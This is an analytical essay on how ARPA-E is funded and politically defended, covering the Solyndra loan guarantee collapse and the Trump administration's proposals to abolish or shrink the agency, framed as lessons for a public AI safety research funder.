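# Political tolerance of failed projects: ARPA-E, the attempts to abolish it, and what a public AI safety funder can learn

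## What ARPA-E does and how Congress pays for it

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a small agency inside the US Department of Energy (DOE). It pays universities, companies and national laboratories to try out energy technologies that are too unproven for private investors, and it expects many of the attempts to fail. Politicians therefore have to decide whether to tolerate failures at taxpayers' expense, as they do with any public funder that takes large risks. Since 2017, President Donald Trump has proposed in his budget requests first to abolish ARPA-E and later to shrink it, but Congress has kept funding it. A government body that funded AI safety research would need similar tolerance from its legislature, since much of that research may also come to nothing.

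### Where the agency came from

In 2005 a committee of the National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science, wrote *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a report on American competitiveness. One of its proposals was an energy agency modeled on DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the committee wanted the agency to have a very small staff that did no research itself and turned over every three to four years. The committee suggested a budget of $300 million for the first year, rising to $1 billion a year within five or six years.

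Congress created ARPA-E in the America COMPETES Act of 2007, under President George W. Bush, but gave it no money until 2009. That year, ARPA-E received $15 million from an ordinary spending law and $400 million from the Recovery Act, an economic stimulus.

The committee would have placed the agency under DOE's under secretary for science, but Congress put it outside the department's hierarchy. The president appoints its director, with Senate confirmation, and the director reports directly to the secretary of energy. Two earlier attempts help explain the choice. From 1977 to 2000, DOE ran an office for novel, high-risk energy research within its ordinary bureaucracy. The office had a budget of $10–11 million a year in the mid-1990s, and the National Academies judge that it never achieved anything transformational. In 2002 Congress set up a DARPA-like agency for homeland security, but its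 parent department mostly steered it toward conventional projects of moderate risk. Both cases suggest that a parent department, left to itself, will not protect risk-taking, though they don't prove that autonomy is what matters, because both organizations also had tiny budgets.

### What it funds and who chooses

Program directors, technical experts hired for renewable three-year terms, do most of the choosing at ARPA-E. Candidates usually pitch an idea for a whole research program at the interview. A new program director reads the literature, visits laboratories and holds a workshop to find a problem that neither companies nor other government programs are working on. The other program directors then look for flaws in the proposal. If it holds up and the agency's director approves it, ARPA-E publishes a call for applications with numerical targets. One 2014 call was for solar modules that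 turned more than 30% of sunlight into usable energy and cost less than $125 per square meter to make.

Applicants first send a concept paper of five to seven pages, which outside experts score. ARPA-E encourages those with the better papers to submit a full application. Experts score the full applications too, and applicants may respond to the criticism. A board, usually chaired by the program director, then recommends projects to the agency's director, who makes the final decision. In the first round, in 2009, ARPA-E received 3,700 concept papers and 334 full applications, and selected 37 projects.

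Nobody in this chain has to follow the outside experts' scores. Franklin Orr, then a DOE under secretary, defended this discretion, saying that "normal peer review kills many promising ideas." It also creates political risk, because a failed project may be traceable to an official who chose not to follow the scores.

ARPA-E's individual awards are small. Projects that test whether a concept works get less than $1 million and last 6 to 18 months. Projects that build a laboratory prototype typically get $2–10 million over three years. In 2017, the National Academies put the average award at $2.7 million. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), an audit by the department's internal watchdog, gives a total of $4.21 billion for more than 1,700 projects since the agency began, or roughly $2.5 million each. Recipients normally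 pay at least 20% of a project's cost, though universities and small businesses can pay less.

In 2012, program directors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that they could deliberately fund several approaches to the same problem at different levels of risk, so that at least one was likely to work. By that logic, the program should be judged as a whole, and the money spent on a failed project in a successful program is part of the cost of finding out which approach was right. A legislator who hears only about the failed project may not see it that way.

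ARPA-E also makes two kinds of award outside its focused programs. Every three years, an OPEN call invites ideas from any area of energy. SCALEUP, which began in 2019, gives later-stage awards to technologies that ARPA-E has already funded. The subjects the agency funds change over time and with administrations. Many early grants went to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, as Grist recounted in August 2026, and the agency now favors power available around the clock. In April 2026 it committed $135 million to fusion over 18 months, about as much as it had spent on fusion since 2014, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026).

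### From the president's request to a signed award

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. ARPA-E's funding goes through several organizations before it reaches researchers.

The budget process begins with a request from the president, which has no legal force. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $200.3 million for ARPA-E, compared with the $350 million that Congress provided for 2026. When Trump first proposed to end the agency in March 2017, Time noted that Congress could fund it anyway.

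Next, the House and Senate appropriations committees each write an energy and water bill with a line for ARPA-E. A cut in one chamber's bill can be dropped when the chambers negotiate. The process is slow. In June 2026, the House was preparing to debate its fiscal 2027 bill (Picon, 2026, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*). A month later, Senate appropriators were stuck (Picon, 2026, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

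Both chambers must then pass the same text and send it to the president. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law almost four months late, on 23 January 2026, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) records. The law covered commerce, justice, science and the interior as well as energy and water. A president cannot veto only part of a bill, so one who wants less money for ARPA-E must either accept the figure or veto the budgets of several departments.

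If Congress has not passed a full-year spending law by 1 October, it can pass a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, which generally lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate. A stopgap can also cover the whole year. The Energy Communities Alliance's *What Does the Reconciliation Bill Mean for the Department of Energy?* explains that energy and water programs ran on a full-year continuing law in fiscal 2025, and the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) shows $460 million for ARPA-E in both 2024 and 2025. A stopgap helps protect an agency that the president wants to cut, but it hinders Congress when it wants to enlarge one. If Congress passes neither a stopgap nor a full-year law, agencies without other money have to shut down most of their work.

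Once the spending bill becomes law, control of the money returns to the executive branch. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, releases it to DOE, which passes it to ARPA-E. The agency then obligates the money, meaning it legally commits to spend it, usually by signing an award. It pays the researchers later, as they send in invoices.

An administration that fails to persuade Congress to cut an agency can still withhold the agency's money at this stage. In 2017, while the proposal to abolish ARPA-E was pending, DOE told the agency not to obligate $91 million it already held. GAO found this illegal in *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation Resulting from Legislative Proposals* (2017). Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel money must send Congress a special message, and must release the money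 unless Congress passes a bill to cancel it within 45 legislative days. Trump had sent no message, but DOE had released the money by the time GAO ruled. *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), a primer from the government watchdog group CREW, uses the case as its example of an unlawful impoundment. In 2025, GAO found that DOE had again illegally blocked money, this time for energy improvements in schools (Dabbs, *DOE broke impoundment act by blocking school funds, GAO finds*, 2025).

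The law is harder to enforce against delays. Also in 2017, DOE checked its funding announcements against the new administration's priorities and held up new awards until it finished each check. For ARPA-E, this lasted from May through September, according to a separate GAO report that made no recommendations. The law allows delays that result from reasonable steps to run a program, so an agency can lose months of a fiscal year without anyone clearly breaking a rule.

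### A ceiling is not a budget

Congress deals with an agency through two sorts of law, which are easy to confuse in news reports. An authorization creates the agency, sets its purposes and often names the most that Congress intends to give it. An appropriation provides the money. In ARPA-E's case the gap between them has been wide, as these figures in millions of dollars show:

| Fiscal year | Gathering Storm proposal | Authorized | Appropriated |
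|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 500 | 300 | none |
| 2009 | 700 | no fixed sum | 415 |
| 2011 | 1,000 | 300 | 180 |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 306 | 275 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 312 | 251 |
| 2014 | 1,000 | none | 280 |
| 2017 | 1,000 | none | 306 |
| 2025 | – | 761 | 460 |

The figures up to 2017 come from the National Academies. The 2025 ceiling is in the current statute, which PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §16538* reproduces. In 2008 the agency had a founding law and an authorization ceiling of $300 million, but no money to spend. From 2014 to 2017 it had no current ceiling, but received at least $280 million every year. A generous authorization is therefore a statement of intent, and an agency's supporters still have to win an appropriation each year. An agency can also keep operating after its authorization ceiling lapses, as long as Congress keeps appropriating money for it.

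### Money that does not expire

Agencies generally lose ordinary one-year money if they have not obligated it by 30 September. But Congress grants ARPA-E's project money "to remain available until expended," which budget officials call a no-year appropriation.

No-year money suits the way ARPA-E works. One early program director spent six months canvassing the field before designing a program on the power grid. After a program is designed, the agency issues a call for proposals, reviews them in two rounds and spends about 90 days negotiating each award. If the money expired in September, staff would be under pressure to sign weak projects in August. They would also have less reason to stop bad projects, since the money recovered might already have expired. Because no-year money doesn't expire, ARPA-E can put recovered funds into better projects.

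ARPA-E also protects projects by setting aside their full cost at the start. A team with a three-year award does not depend on the next two appropriations if it meets its milestones. A budget cut therefore mainly affects future awards, and the damage takes a while to show.

Staff money expires sooner than project money. The fiscal 2027 request includes $40 million for "program direction," which covers salaries, travel, contractors and offices for about 63 staff. That money expires on 30 September 2028, after two fiscal years, probably because salaries recur every year, so there is no long project to protect, and a time limit gives Congress some control over the size of the staff. If program direction ran out, the agency could still have millions for research but nobody to sign or supervise the awards. Cutting program direction could therefore stall research funding, but the 2027 request leaves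 it unchanged and cuts project money by 48% instead.

No-year money also has a drawback, because unspent balances build up where budget officials can see them. The $91 million that DOE held back in 2017 came from such balances. Trump's request would have canceled about half of it and spent the rest on closing the agency.

### How a project can go wrong

Some ARPA-E projects miss their technical goals, and the agency plans for this. It agrees on milestones with each team, asks for targets that go "to the edge, but not over," and reviews progress at fixed points where it can continue, redirect or end the project. When Congress founded the agency, its negotiators wrote that the director should start projects quickly and end them just as quickly if they missed their milestones. By May 2015, ARPA-E had ended 21 of some 400 projects early for missing milestones. That surely understates the number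 of technical failures, because the agency can also extend a deadline or soften a milestone, and a disappointing project can run to its end date. Outsiders learn little about any of these failures, and a National Academies evaluation of August 2026 urged ARPA-E to communicate more of the lessons from projects that missed their milestones, according to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026).

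Other projects produce a technology but not a viable business. Natron Energy developed sodium-ion batteries with ARPA-E money and in 2024 announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina. It could not find investors for the factory and shut down in 2025. Grist blames Trump's re-election, which it says reduced private interest in electric vehicles. That may not be the full explanation, but a program director choosing battery research years earlier could hardly have foreseen the shutdown.

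Of these failures, only bad management of the money amounts to misconduct. ARPA-E has had some lapses, mostly in paperwork. In 2011 the DOE Office of Inspector General visited three recipients and questioned $280,387 in costs at two of them, about a tenth of one average award. It also found that ARPA-E had not finished its rules for monitoring recipients and ending bad awards, because staff had been rushing to get the stimulus money out. In the 2026 audit, ARPA-E could not document required site visits for 9 of 20 awards. Officials said that two of the nine visits had taken place without a record, and attributed the rest to causes such as the pandemic and the 2019 government shutdown. The auditors had picked the 20 awards by judgment, so the share cannot be reliably applied to the other 1,700. They found no inventions that recipients had hidden.

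These distinctions matter to an auditor, but the public easily misses them. In each case the federal government spent money and no product resulted, which is enough for a critic to call it waste. Few people who read about a bankrupt energy company, such as Solyndra, the solar manufacturer whose loan DOE had guaranteed, will ask whether the technology, the market or the management was at fault.

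## How Solyndra's collapse became a cost to a whole department

Solyndra got its money from DOE's loan program, a separate office from ARPA-E that helps finance factories and power plants. But the two belong to the same department, and the 2009 stimulus enlarged both. The Trump administration also asked Congress to end both in 2017, when it proposed eliminating ARPA-E and both of DOE's loan programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's FY2018 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*.

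A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. Solyndra's lender was the Federal Financing Bank, which is part of the US Treasury, so taxpayers carried the risk as both lender and guarantor.

### How DOE came to lend the money

Solyndra, founded in California in 2005, made cylindrical solar panels for flat commercial roofs. Unlike most panels, Solyndra's contained no polysilicon, a purified form of silicon. This looked like a large advantage in early 2008, when polysilicon cost as much as $460 a kilogram. At that price, polysilicon added nearly $3 per watt to the cost of rivals' panels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011).

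Solyndra applied for a loan guarantee in December 2006, under President George W. Bush. Congress had created the loan program the year before but had not yet funded it. The fullest account of what followed is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Solyndra Failure* (2012), which the committee's Republican staff wrote, largely from emails obtained from the government and investors. In early 2008 the loan office had four federal employees, and members of Congress were complaining that it was too slow. In January 2009 DOE's credit committee sent Solyndra's application back as "premature" because it lacked information about the company's competitors.

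Borrowers originally had to pay a fee to cover the government's expected loss on their loans. Then Congress passed the stimulus, which provided $2.5 billion to pay the fee for them and gave DOE a deadline of 30 September 2011. On 5 March 2009, in a call with the White House, a DOE adviser scheduled Solyndra's approval to fit a speech that President Barack Obama was to give two weeks later. DOE had not yet settled how much of their own money Solyndra's owners would put in, and it had no draft of the independent market study. The Center for Public Integrity and ABC News found that neither the legal review nor the marketing review was final when DOE announced its conditional approval that month. DOE never got the information about competitors.

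The White House and DOE planned a ceremony for the deal, with Energy Secretary Steven Chu on site and Vice President Joe Biden joining by satellite, before the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had begun its own review. OMB usually took 28 days for such reviews but completed this one in nine. On 31 August, the head of its energy branch asked for a postponement and attached four news articles about falling solar prices. DOE still closed the $535 million deal in September.

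### The price of everyone else's panels

High polysilicon prices had drawn in new producers, and by 2009 the price had fallen to between $50 and $70 a kilogram, where it stayed. At $50, polysilicon added only about 33 cents a watt to the cost of a rival's panel, so Solyndra had lost most of its advantage before its new factory opened. Manufacturers in China and Taiwan were also expanding quickly. The average panel price fell from more than $3.50 a watt in 2008 to about $1.75 in 2010 and less than $1.20 in August 2011. Around 2010, Solyndra was charging $3.24 a watt for panels that, by one analyst's estimate, cost it more than $6 a watt to make. It hoped to cut its price to between $2.00 and $2.35. Meanwhile, European governments were cutting the subsidies that supported most of the sales it had lined up.

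In March 2010 Solyndra's auditor expressed "substantial doubt" that the company could stay in business. Obama visited the factory two months later. White House aides had been looking for a stimulus success in the San Francisco area, and one thought Solyndra would do "if advance likes the photos," referring to the team that arranges presidential trips. Two days before the visit, a venture capitalist who had donated to Obama warned the White House about the auditor's letter. DOE replied that such letters were standard for companies about to sell shares to the public. At the factory Obama said that "the true engine of economic growth will always be companies like Solyndra," and a framed picture of the visit soon hung in a West Wing stairwell.

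By the end of 2010 Solyndra had run out of cash. In February 2011 DOE agreed to a rescue in which investors put in another $75 million and would be repaid before the government. The committee's Republicans held that this broke the 2005 law behind the loan program, but DOE's lawyers had concluded that it did not. In August the administration considered and rejected a second rescue. Solyndra announced its closure on 31 August and filed for bankruptcy on 6 September 2011, having drawn $527 million of the loan. About 1,100 people lost their jobs. The government stood to recover $24 million, according to Physics Today's *DOE support of Solyndra cost US government a half-billion dollars* (2012).

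### Hearings and advertisements

The House committee had opened its investigation in February 2011, half a year before the bankruptcy. It held five hearings, issued three subpoenas and collected more than 300,000 pages of documents. At the September hearing on what Solyndra's executives knew, the two executives invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. Chu was the only witness at the last hearing, in November.

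The committee focused much of its attention on George Kaiser, who had raised money for Obama's 2008 campaign. The investment arm of his family foundation had put about $430 million into Solyndra and owned 39% of it. The foundation and the White House first denied that he had ever discussed the company with anyone at the White House, but the committee found that he had done so in February 2010. In a separate embarrassment, a DOE adviser who had also raised money for Obama promised to stay out of the loan decision because his wife's law firm worked for Solyndra, but then pushed for the loan anyway.

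Nobody produced evidence that DOE had approved the loan to reward a donor, though the circumstances looked bad. *Romney's Solar Flareout* (Farley, 2012), a review for FactCheck.org, cites a Washington Post analysis of thousands of memos and emails. The Post found no sign that anyone had pressed for the loan on a contributor's behalf. It did conclude that politics had "infused" the program at every level, but it was referring to the administration's eagerness to promote green energy. A White House spokesman told the Center for Public Integrity (2012) that the loan had been a "merit based decision."

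Solyndra still became an issue in the 2012 presidential election. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, had spent $2.4 million on advertisements about it in the autumn of 2011. In January the group began a $6 million campaign, most of it for television in Michigan, North Carolina, Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin, according to ABC News' *Seeking to Muddy Waters on Layoffs* (2012). Mitt Romney, who became the Republican nominee, gave a speech outside Solyndra's empty headquarters in May. One of his advertisements claimed DOE's inspector general had found that officials had steered contracts to "friends and family." Farley points out that the inspector general had only listed this among the things he was investigating. In July Romney's campaign issued a release headed *President Obama's Political Payoffs Produced Middle-Class Layoffs At Solyndra* (2012).

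Between April and October, outside groups spent $10.78 million on presidential ads that mentioned Solyndra, according to a count by the liberal site ThinkProgress reported in Grist's *Almost $11 million spent on Solyndra attack ads*. Yet in an October poll by NBC News and the Wall Street Journal, 58% of registered voters did not know what Solyndra was, and Obama won the election. The poll can't rule out an effect on a few voters in close states. The people clearly hurt by the failure were DOE officials, who had to hand over their emails and testify, and who would then have to decide whether to sign the next risky loan.

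### Did Solyndra show that DOE chose badly?

In August 2015, after four years, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) put most of the blame on the company, whose officials had given DOE false and misleading information when they applied and while they drew the money. Solyndra had claimed that customers would pay extra for its panels because they were cheap to install. It had knowingly overstated that premium by as much as 65%, according to The Washington Times' *Solyndra misled government*. The auditors also called DOE's checks "less than fully effective," since some of Solyndra's submissions would have exposed the earlier claims on a close reading. POWER's *OIG* adds that political pressure may have been a reason for the lapse.

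The critics' best case rests on warnings that DOE had before it signed, and does not require any corruption. DOE's credit committees asked twice for information about competitors and didn't get it. The market study did not mention China. Solyndra's financial model assumed that the company would sell every panel as soon as it was made, and forecast gross profits of around half of revenue when the average American manufacturer made a third. The loan office's director of credit policy asked twice whether the company had enough working capital. By August 2012, three of the first five companies with guarantees under the stimulus program, including Solyndra, had filed for bankruptcy.

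The critics seem to be right that the loan was a bad decision, and that the ceremonies made it worse by setting dates that the reviews then had to meet. DOE's defenders say that this is hindsight. In March 2008 the consultancy Lux Research expected polysilicon to stay scarce into 2010, as Scientific American's *How Solyndra's Failure Promises a Brighter Future for Solar Power* recounts. Private investors also put about $1 billion into Solyndra, so DOE was not the only one fooled. That forecast would be a good defense of a loan signed in 2008, but DOE signed in September 2009, when the price had already collapsed and OMB's staff were circulating articles about it.

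It is harder to judge the whole program. The Manhattan Institute cites a study in which 22 of the program's 26 projects had a "junk" credit rating or worse, and says the government essentially wasted $16 billion. But most of the borrowers did not default. An independent review for the White House in early 2012, which excluded Solyndra, estimated possible losses of up to $2.7 billion, less than the $10 billion Congress had expected.

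Montgomery, an economist who testified before the House oversight committee, objected that private lenders will finance a sound project and that a slightly cheaper loan won't save an unsound one. In October 2010, White House aides had told Obama that some of the money was going to projects that would probably have gone ahead without it. On this view, the program deserves little credit for a low default rate, because the safest borrowers may be the ones who needed it least. The solar farms DOE backed, for instance, often had contracts to sell their power before they were built. The argument is weaker for the first plants of a new kind, which banks may refuse to finance just because nobody has built one. Either way, an office that may lend only to projects that it expects to repay and that private lenders won't finance has few to choose from.

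### Why one failure outweighed the rest

Solyndra was unusually easy to attack because the story had one company with a memorable name, a single sum that fitted into a headline, a picture of the president at the factory, and a rich donor among the owners. Borrowers that made their payments on time were not newsworthy enough to counter it. Romney's advertisement even cited First Solar and SunPower as further failures because of their losses and layoffs, although the solar farms that DOE had backed were going largely to plan.

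Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. How far this sensitivity affects actual voting is disputed. He wrote that politicians therefore keep politically dangerous choices off the agenda, pass decisions to somebody else, find a scapegoat, or abandon a position once it becomes unpopular. Applied to a lender, the theory predicts that officials will turn down a loan with a good chance of a large public benefit if it also carries a small chance of a spectacular default, because nobody holds hearings about a company that was refused a loan.

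The effect can reach the program's supporters. The Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle*, a critique of government programs to commercialize technology, warns that supporters will be reluctant to allow many failures, for fear that opponents will present each one as proof that the whole program has failed. *Policy failures, blame games and changes to policy practice* (2018) also argues that fights over blame change how an organization works afterward and make its decisions more political.

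In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) seem to predict the opposite. They studied six federal technology programs, among them the space shuttle, synthetic fuels and the breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. They worried that the government cannot stop a large project once its jobs and contracts are spread over many congressional districts, because its technical prospects then hardly matter. In an interview with Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), Linda Cohen gave the example of the breeder reactor planned at Clinch River in Tennessee. The reasons for building it had gone by about 1975, but the government kept at it for another eight years and cut breeder research to pay for it. Cohen didn't count a program as a failure just because it never made money. She said a project provides information about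 whether something will work, and the government fails when it ignores that information. By that test four of the six programs failed.

Solyndra had one site in one state, so there was little pork to spread around. Yet DOE kept it going, and the House committee's explanation is that some officials would do almost anything to keep the first company with a guarantee from failing. On that account, fear of blame caused the kind of delay that Cohen and her colleagues had attributed to local jobs. In January 2011 DOE estimated that it could recover $93 million to $99 million by liquidating the company at once. Instead it lent about $72 million more, and later stood to get back $24 million. On those figures, waiting cost the public about $140 million.

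Hart (2017), in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, looked at 53 energy demonstration projects that the Obama administration began between 2009 and 2011. Demonstration projects are first attempts to run a technology at realistic scale, at a stage between research and commercial lending. Hart found that DOE was better at ending the bad ones than *The Technology Pork Barrel* would suggest, but warned that the conditions that made this possible might not last. Politicians may also have less to fear from admitting failure than they think. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it. It is unclear whether accepting blame would help an official with a half-billion-dollar default and a donor to explain.

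### A lender's losses and a funder's losses

Lending the money made things worse, because the most a lender can get back is its principal with interest. Suppose an office lends $100 million to each of 20 companies and earns $5 million on each repaid loan after the Treasury's borrowing costs. If 19 companies repay and one repays nothing, the office gains $95 million and loses $100 million, a net loss of $5 million even though 95% of its loans were repaid.

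The loan to Tesla shows the same limit, even though it succeeded. The EFI Foundation's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs* describes how DOE lent the company about $460 million in 2010 for its first large factory. Tesla repaid the loan in full, with interest, in 2013. But the enormous rise in Tesla's value went to its shareholders, so the best-known success in the portfolio could not pay for Solyndra the way one good bet can pay for many bad ones in a venture capital fund.

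A public lender may still do a lot of good that its accounts don't show. *The politics of commercial R&D programs* (1991), a chapter in Cohen and Noll's book, points out that public decisions should count benefits to people outside the company, including competitors who copy it. DOE put $4.6 billion into the first five American solar farms larger than 100 megawatts. If that made banks more willing to finance the sixth, the benefit went to the company that built it.

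Nobody expects a grant to be repaid, so the public doesn't "lose" the money at a later date, and a failed project has no default for a reporter to write about. But a grant program's defenders also can't point to repayments when a critic asks what the taxpayers got.

The Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation* reports that the department's loan office had paid out $50.9 billion by 28 February 2026 and collected $17.6 billion in principal and $6.6 billion in interest. Actual and estimated losses came to $1.03 billion, or 2.0% of the money paid out, and Solyndra accounts for roughly half of those losses. The interest isn't profit, because the Treasury had to borrow the money first. Borrowers also still owe $32.6 billion, some of which may never be repaid. Even so, the loss rate is low for a lender that is supposed to finance new technology, but it has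 done little to change what people remember about the program.

ARPA-E deals in much smaller sums. Solyndra's guarantee was larger than the agency's whole budget for 2025. For ARPA-E to lose as much, about 215 average-sized projects would have to fail completely. Those failures would be spread across different years and places, and most of the projects would not have had a presidential visit. This gives ARPA-E real protection, though critics can still single out a bankrupt company that received a small grant.

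### What happened to the lending

DOE was still lending on 30 September 2011, less than a month after Solyndra filed for bankruptcy. That day, the last of its authority under the stimulus, it closed a $1.2 billion loan guarantee for a SunPower solar farm and a $1.4 billion one for a program to put solar panels on warehouse roofs. Solyndra had been that program's first supplier. Lending then nearly stopped. From 2014 DOE guaranteed $12 billion for new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, but it closed no loans for any other project until 2022.

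Fear can explain only part of the gap, because the end of the stimulus program would have caused a sharp drop anyway. The older program was still open, but its borrowers again had to pay the government's expected loss themselves. This fee could reach tens of millions of dollars, and it was higher for riskier projects. Many companies that DOE might have wanted to help presumably didn't apply because of it.

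Expired authority can't fully explain the gap in lending either. According to the Inspector General, DOE could still guarantee another $40 billion in 2015. The separate program that had lent to Tesla did not end with the stimulus, and it had money to cover expected losses. Congress provided that money in 2009, and some of it was still unspent when DOE wrote its budget request for 2026. Yet the program made no new loans for about 11 years. It had its own reasons for caution, since two of its borrowers had defaulted. Carmakers may also have found cheaper financing elsewhere after the financial crisis, so weak demand could explain part of the gap.

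The evidence that fear of another Solyndra slowed later lending is mostly circumstantial. The Inspector General listed "a loss of confidence in the loan guarantee program" among the costs of Solyndra. Fred Upton, the Republican who chaired the House committee, claimed in a statement carried by Ripon Advance that the committee's oversight had forced DOE to do its due diligence on later loans. If he was right, some of the slowdown was better checking, which was the purpose of the hearings. The deadline most likely caused the sudden stop in 2011, and the fee, weak demand and fear of another Solyndra probably combined to make the gap so long, though nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

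Congress eventually returned to the program, and laws passed in 2021 and 2022 raised its lending authority to more than $400 billion, as GAO reports. New loans followed. The second Trump administration renamed the office Energy Dominance Financing and turned it toward nuclear power, fossil fuels and the grid, rather than carrying out what the first had proposed. In January 2026 the Department of Energy said it was revising or eliminating more than $83 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden years. But the office has kept lending. The department's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* (2025) lists a total of $94.0 billion issued by the end of September 2025, and five months later the total was $124.7 billion. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, has called the office "the most efficient tool we have in the Department" for helping new energy technologies.

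## The proposals to abolish or shrink ARPA-E, and the reasons given

In Trump's first term, his officials argued for closing ARPA-E because private investors should pay for this kind of research. They did not point to its failed projects, as the House committee had pointed to Solyndra. When Trump returned to office in 2025, his officials dropped the argument about private investors and asked Congress for a smaller agency.

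### Eleven years of requests

This table covers new money only, in millions of dollars. It leaves out old balances that a president wanted to cancel.

| Fiscal year | Requested by | Request | Enacted | Aim of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Obama | 500 | 306 | Expand |
| 2018 | Trump | 20 | 353 | Close |
| 2019 | Trump | 0 | 366 | Close |
| 2020 | Trump | 0 | 425 | Close |
| 2021 | Trump | 21 | 427 | Close |
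| 2022 | Biden | 500 | 450 | Expand |
| 2023 | Biden | 700 | 470 | Expand |
| 2024 | Biden | 650 | 460 | Expand |
| 2025 | Biden | 450 | 460 | Hold roughly steady |
| 2026 | Trump | 200 | 350 | Shrink |
| 2027 | Trump | 200 | No law by mid-November 2026 | Shrink |

Congress gave ARPA-E $353 million for 2018, the agency's largest appropriation up to then, excluding the 2009 stimulus. In three of his four budgets, Biden asked for more than Congress provided.

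The closure requests would have let existing projects continue. For 2018, Trump requested $20 million for staff and permission to spend another $45 million in unspent money on completing existing awards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The office would then have shut in fiscal 2019. The 2021 request included $21.3 million to supervise about 350 active projects and nothing for new ones. The administration also asked Congress to take back $332 million that ARPA-E had not yet committed, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). With the $21.3 million counted, the agency would have lost about $311 million overall.

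The requests for 2026 and 2027 would keep ARPA-E operating. For 2026, DOE planned up to four new focused programs and a staff of 58, down from 67. For 2027, it plans up to two new focused programs, an OPEN call and more SCALEUP awards. Each request includes $160 million for projects, which would pay for about 64 awards at the historical average of roughly $2.5 million each, compared with 168 at the 2025 funding level.

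Congress raised ARPA-E's appropriations by about 40% between 2017 and 2021, while Trump was asking it to close the agency. It reduced them by 24% in 2026, when he asked only for a cut. These two episodes can't show that asking for a cut works better than asking for closure, since much else in Washington had changed in between.

### From who should pay to how much

The administration's first reason, given in March 2017, was that DOE would concentrate on early-stage research and rely on private companies for later-stage research and commercialization, according to a Congressional Research Service summary (2017). In the full request in May, officials made a bolder claim about ARPA-E: "The private sector is better positioned to finance disruptive energy research and development" (quoted in Electronic Design's *Trump's Budget Calls to Eliminate ARPA-E*).

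Elsewhere, the Department of Energy's *FY 2018 Congressional Budget Request* (2017) makes nearly the opposite case for the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), one of the department's applied research offices. It defends research so slow and uncertain that it is "unlikely that industry will invest significant R&D on their own," and says companies typically look for marginal improvements within two to four years. The two passages are compatible if ARPA-E's work is closer to a finished product than the research EERE would have kept. But some ARPA-E awards only test whether a concept works, which is hard to call late-stage research.

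By the 2020 budget, the emphasis had moved to efficiency. In *Department of Energy*, the budget's chapter on the department, the Office of Management and Budget proposed closing ARPA-E to make better use of taxpayers' money and to put energy research under a single national strategy. It also wanted to "integrate the positive aspects of ARPA-E" into the applied research offices. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 Budget Request for the Department of Energy* lists three loan programs that the administration wanted to end at the same time. For those, the budget office still argued that private lenders were better placed to finance commercially viable projects.

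PV Tech's *Trump proposes slashing energy research funding in 2021 budget* reports that the administration's budget request counted ARPA-E among its "costly, wasteful, or duplicative" programs. The agency's director had to present this request to House appropriators. In *Statement of the Director of ARPA-E, Lane Genatowski*, Genatowski (2020) told them that the applied offices would take over ARPA-E's "approach to technology development." He spent most of the rest of his statement on the agency's achievements, including 82 new companies and 385 patents, and on ten research programs worth $287.5 million announced since October.

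The second Trump administration dropped the claim about private investors. In its 2026 request, the Department of Energy called ARPA-E's projects "too early on in the development process for private sector support." The department's *FY 2017 Congressional Budget Justification*, issued under Obama, had described them in almost the same words, as "too early for private sector investment." That left only the amount in dispute. The department said it was cutting the agency to "a fiscally responsible level for high risk, high reward research," and it repeated the sentence for 2027. It did not explain in either year why $200 million was the responsible level. In August 2026 the department told Grist that ARPA-E was backing "breakthrough, high-risk technologies" and that the proposed cut showed "fiscal discipline."

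The administration named no failed ARPA-E project in its 2020, 2026 or 2027 requests, and Genatowski named none when he presented the 2021 request. The reason the administration gave in 2017 would have applied even if every project had succeeded. The public case for abolition therefore rested on the role of government, not on failure. Officials may have had other motives. ARPA-E had developed under Obama and had spent heavily on clean energy, and a word like "wasteful" may have made some readers think of Solyndra. But an agency can't answer the officials' stated argument by choosing safer projects, and some of ARPA-E's critics already thought its projects were too safe.

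### The case for abolition

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted to end ARPA-E well before Trump took office. Its *Eliminate the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy Program*, part of a long list of proposed budget cuts, estimated that this would save $284 million in 2016 and $3 billion over ten years. The foundation argued that ARPA-E was supposed to fund risky work that private investors would not fund, but had broken this rule by giving several grants to companies that were neither especially risky nor short of private backers.

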